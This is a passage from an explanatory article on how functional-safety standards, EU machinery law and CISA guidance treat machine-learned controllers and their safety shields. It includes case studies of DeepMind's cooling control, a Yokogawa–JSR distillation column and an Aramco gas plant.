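The draft of part 1 also contained a note allowing the concept of a SIL to apply to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could then truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running a neural network, and buyers could easily misunderstand the rating. It would describe how reliably the computer executes the network and would not be evidence that the network's decisions are right.

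BSI's text of the draft also excluded any safety system that could meet the tolerable risk on its own and whose required performance was below SIL 1. A simple shield on a low-risk machine might fall under this exclusion. Its developers could then build it as they liked, but they could not claim a SIL for it.

### Changes that affect shields without mentioning AI

Several other changes in the third edition could matter as much to a shield's designer as the rule on class II. According to Genorma, part 2 introduces requirements on common cause failures. Part 4 adds definitions for common cause "initiators" and common cause "coupling". The terms suggest a distinction between the event that starts a failure and the connection through which it reaches several parts. For example, a power surge could be an initiator and a shared supply the coupling. For a policy and its shield, the initiator might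 be bad training data, and the coupling might be that both learned from it.

IEC also defines three levels of independence for people, and part 1 has new requirements on independence in safety assurance. These address the problem of one team building both the training simulator and the shield's model. However, a separate reviewer can still share the team's mistaken belief about the process.

Part 3 adds requirements on regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. Any learned software inside a safety function would need this after retraining. Retraining can change a network's response to many inputs at once, so engineers would have less reason than usual to test only the part they meant to change. Part 3 also gives separate guidance on "data driven systems", which in this standard has traditionally meant programs that engineers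 adapt with configuration data, such as a table of limits. IEC's list of changes does not link the phrase to machine learning.

AI used as a design tool comes under the new requirements for off-line support tools, the programs engineers use to develop safety software. The 2025 draft distinguished direct verification of a tool's output, which did not depend on any other software tool, from indirect verification, which did.

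If an AI program writes the logic for the low-flow trip, an engineer can verify it directly by reading the few lines and working through them by hand. Checking them with a second program would be indirect verification, and that program could have the same fault as the first, particularly if both are language models. Because direct verification is easy for a trip this small, AI is probably easier to accept as a tool for designing simple protection than as the protection itself.

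### European machinery law and security guidance

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 also distinguishes between learning in a machine's ordinary controls and learning in its safety functions. It replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to its text. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety component that performs a safety function and whose behaviour evolves fully or partly by itself through machine learning. The same applies to learned safety systems built into a machine.

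On the packaging machine with the rotating blade, a learned camera system that stops the blade when it recognises a hand would need this independent assessment. A learned policy that only chooses the cutting speed would not need it, as long as a conventional interlock still protected the operator. It is less clear how the rule applies to a network that developers train once and then freeze, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

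The regulation also requires that the control systems of machines with some autonomy not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded. A shield that keeps a robot arm within a fixed boundary is a natural way to meet the first requirement. The regulation doesn't require the shield to run on a separate computer, so designers still need the robot standards to decide how reliable it must be.

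Government security agencies have approached the same systems with cyberattacks in mind. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance asks companies to consider whether they need AI when an established method would do the job, and advises them to keep people responsible for decisions and to provide a fallback to conventional or manual control.

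CISA and its partners strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants. They also warn that operators may lose the skills they need to take over when the AI fails. The operator at Tempe was not watching the road, but even a refinery operator who watches attentively might respond badly for lack of practice if a policy has handled every disturbance for two years.

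The guidance favours sending the data the AI needs out of the plant without giving an outside system permanent access to the control network. This is straightforward for a program that only makes predictions. But a policy that runs in a remote data centre has to send commands back, and an attacker might use the same connection. The shield should therefore be on the plant's side of the connection, where it can check every command regardless of who sent it.

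### Google's cooling plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a learned controller in regular industrial use. At first, Google's neural networks recommended settings, which people entered by hand. The operators found this laborious, so Google let the system control the cooling equipment directly.

The controller works in a cycle:

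1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The program discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently, and checks the rest against a list of safety constraints that the operators have defined.
4. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre.
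5. The local control system checks this action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Operators can switch off AI control at any time, returning the plant to its conventional rules. In some circumstances the plant switches back automatically. DeepMind restricted the policy to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after nine months, but its post gives too little detail about the comparison for an outsider to reproduce these figures. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system more fully. The system saved about 9 and 13 percent in live experiments at two commercial sites. Because the buildings and baseline were different, these results don't contradict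 the larger figure, but they are probably a better guide to what another company could expect.

The check in step 5 functions as a post-shield. It runs on site, so it continues to work if the cloud program sends a bad command. DeepMind called the two checks redundant, but did not document whether they used different sensors or whether different people wrote their limits. Suppose each check misses 1 percent of dangerous commands. If they failed independently, both would miss one dangerous command in 10,000. If half of each check's misses came from a wrong limit shared by both lists, both would miss about one in 200.

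The post also says little about protection outside the control system. Large chillers normally have their own trips for conditions such as excessive pressure, and overheated servers can shut themselves down. Such devices would limit the damage from a bad policy, but the post doesn't describe them or establish that they were independent. The safety constraints it does describe mostly keep the cooling plant within its operating range, so they are more like good BPCS logic than like an SIS with a known PFD.

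### A distillation column in Japan

In March 2022 the control system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a learned policy had run part of a chemical plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February. The policy was trained with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning method that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It operated distillation column valves that experienced staff had been adjusting by hand, a task the companies had not managed to automate with conventional control.

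The policy had to maintain a suitable liquid level in the column and keep the product within its specification, while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies reported that it did so despite rain, snow and temperature changes, and that the product was good enough to ship. They had developed the policy with a simulator before connecting it to the plant.

JSR's synthetic rubber business, including this plant, then became ENEOS Materials. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced that they had adopted the policy permanently after almost a year of use. They reported that steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control. The policy also kept working after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and it did not need a new model.

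Both companies had an interest in a good result, and they tested the policy on only one column. Even so, the long run is much better evidence than a simulation, and shipping the product is a practical test of its quality. The 40 percent figure doesn't measure the general advantage of learning over conventional automation, because the baseline was people turning valves by hand.

The record is weaker as evidence of safety. If no dangerous failure occurred in the 35 days, we can rule out only rates above about 31 a year with 95 percent confidence. A full year without one would lower that limit to about 3 a year. To show that the policy fails dangerously no more than 0.1 times a year, the rate companies usually assume for a control loop, one column would have to run for about 30 years without a dangerous failure. This assumes that the policy and the plant stay the same throughout, which is already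 doubtful given the modifications during maintenance.

The announcements do not describe which trips protected the column, whether these had separate sensors and valves, or how an operator would have taken back control. The staff had run the column by hand until shortly before the first test, so they should have been able to do so again. People who join the plant now may be less able to. An ordinary chemical plant would have had an SIS where its hazard analysis required one, and there is no reason to think this plant was an exception. But we can't tell from the absence of a reported accident whether the policy never needed the trips or they stopped it several times.

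### Gas treatment in Saudi Arabia

In late 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger application at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several learned controllers run the removal of acid gases, in which a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out of the liquid so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in electricity use, along with less manual intervention.

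These are again a supplier's early results. The controllers work through Yokogawa's ordinary control system, which places them on the BPCS side of the separation, but the announcement does not document whether the trips are independent. Independence matters more here than in a data centre because hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous. Using several policies at once also adds a failure mode that a single policy doesn't have. Each policy could keep its own part of the process within limits while their combined actions disturbed the gas treatment, and a shield that checked each policy separately might miss the disturbance.

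Less manual intervention could mean that the process has become steadier, or that operators now let the policies handle disturbances. Comparing the number of demands on the safety functions before and after the change would help distinguish the two. A plant that follows IEC 61511 should already have these counts, but neither Yokogawa's announcements nor DeepMind's post includes them.
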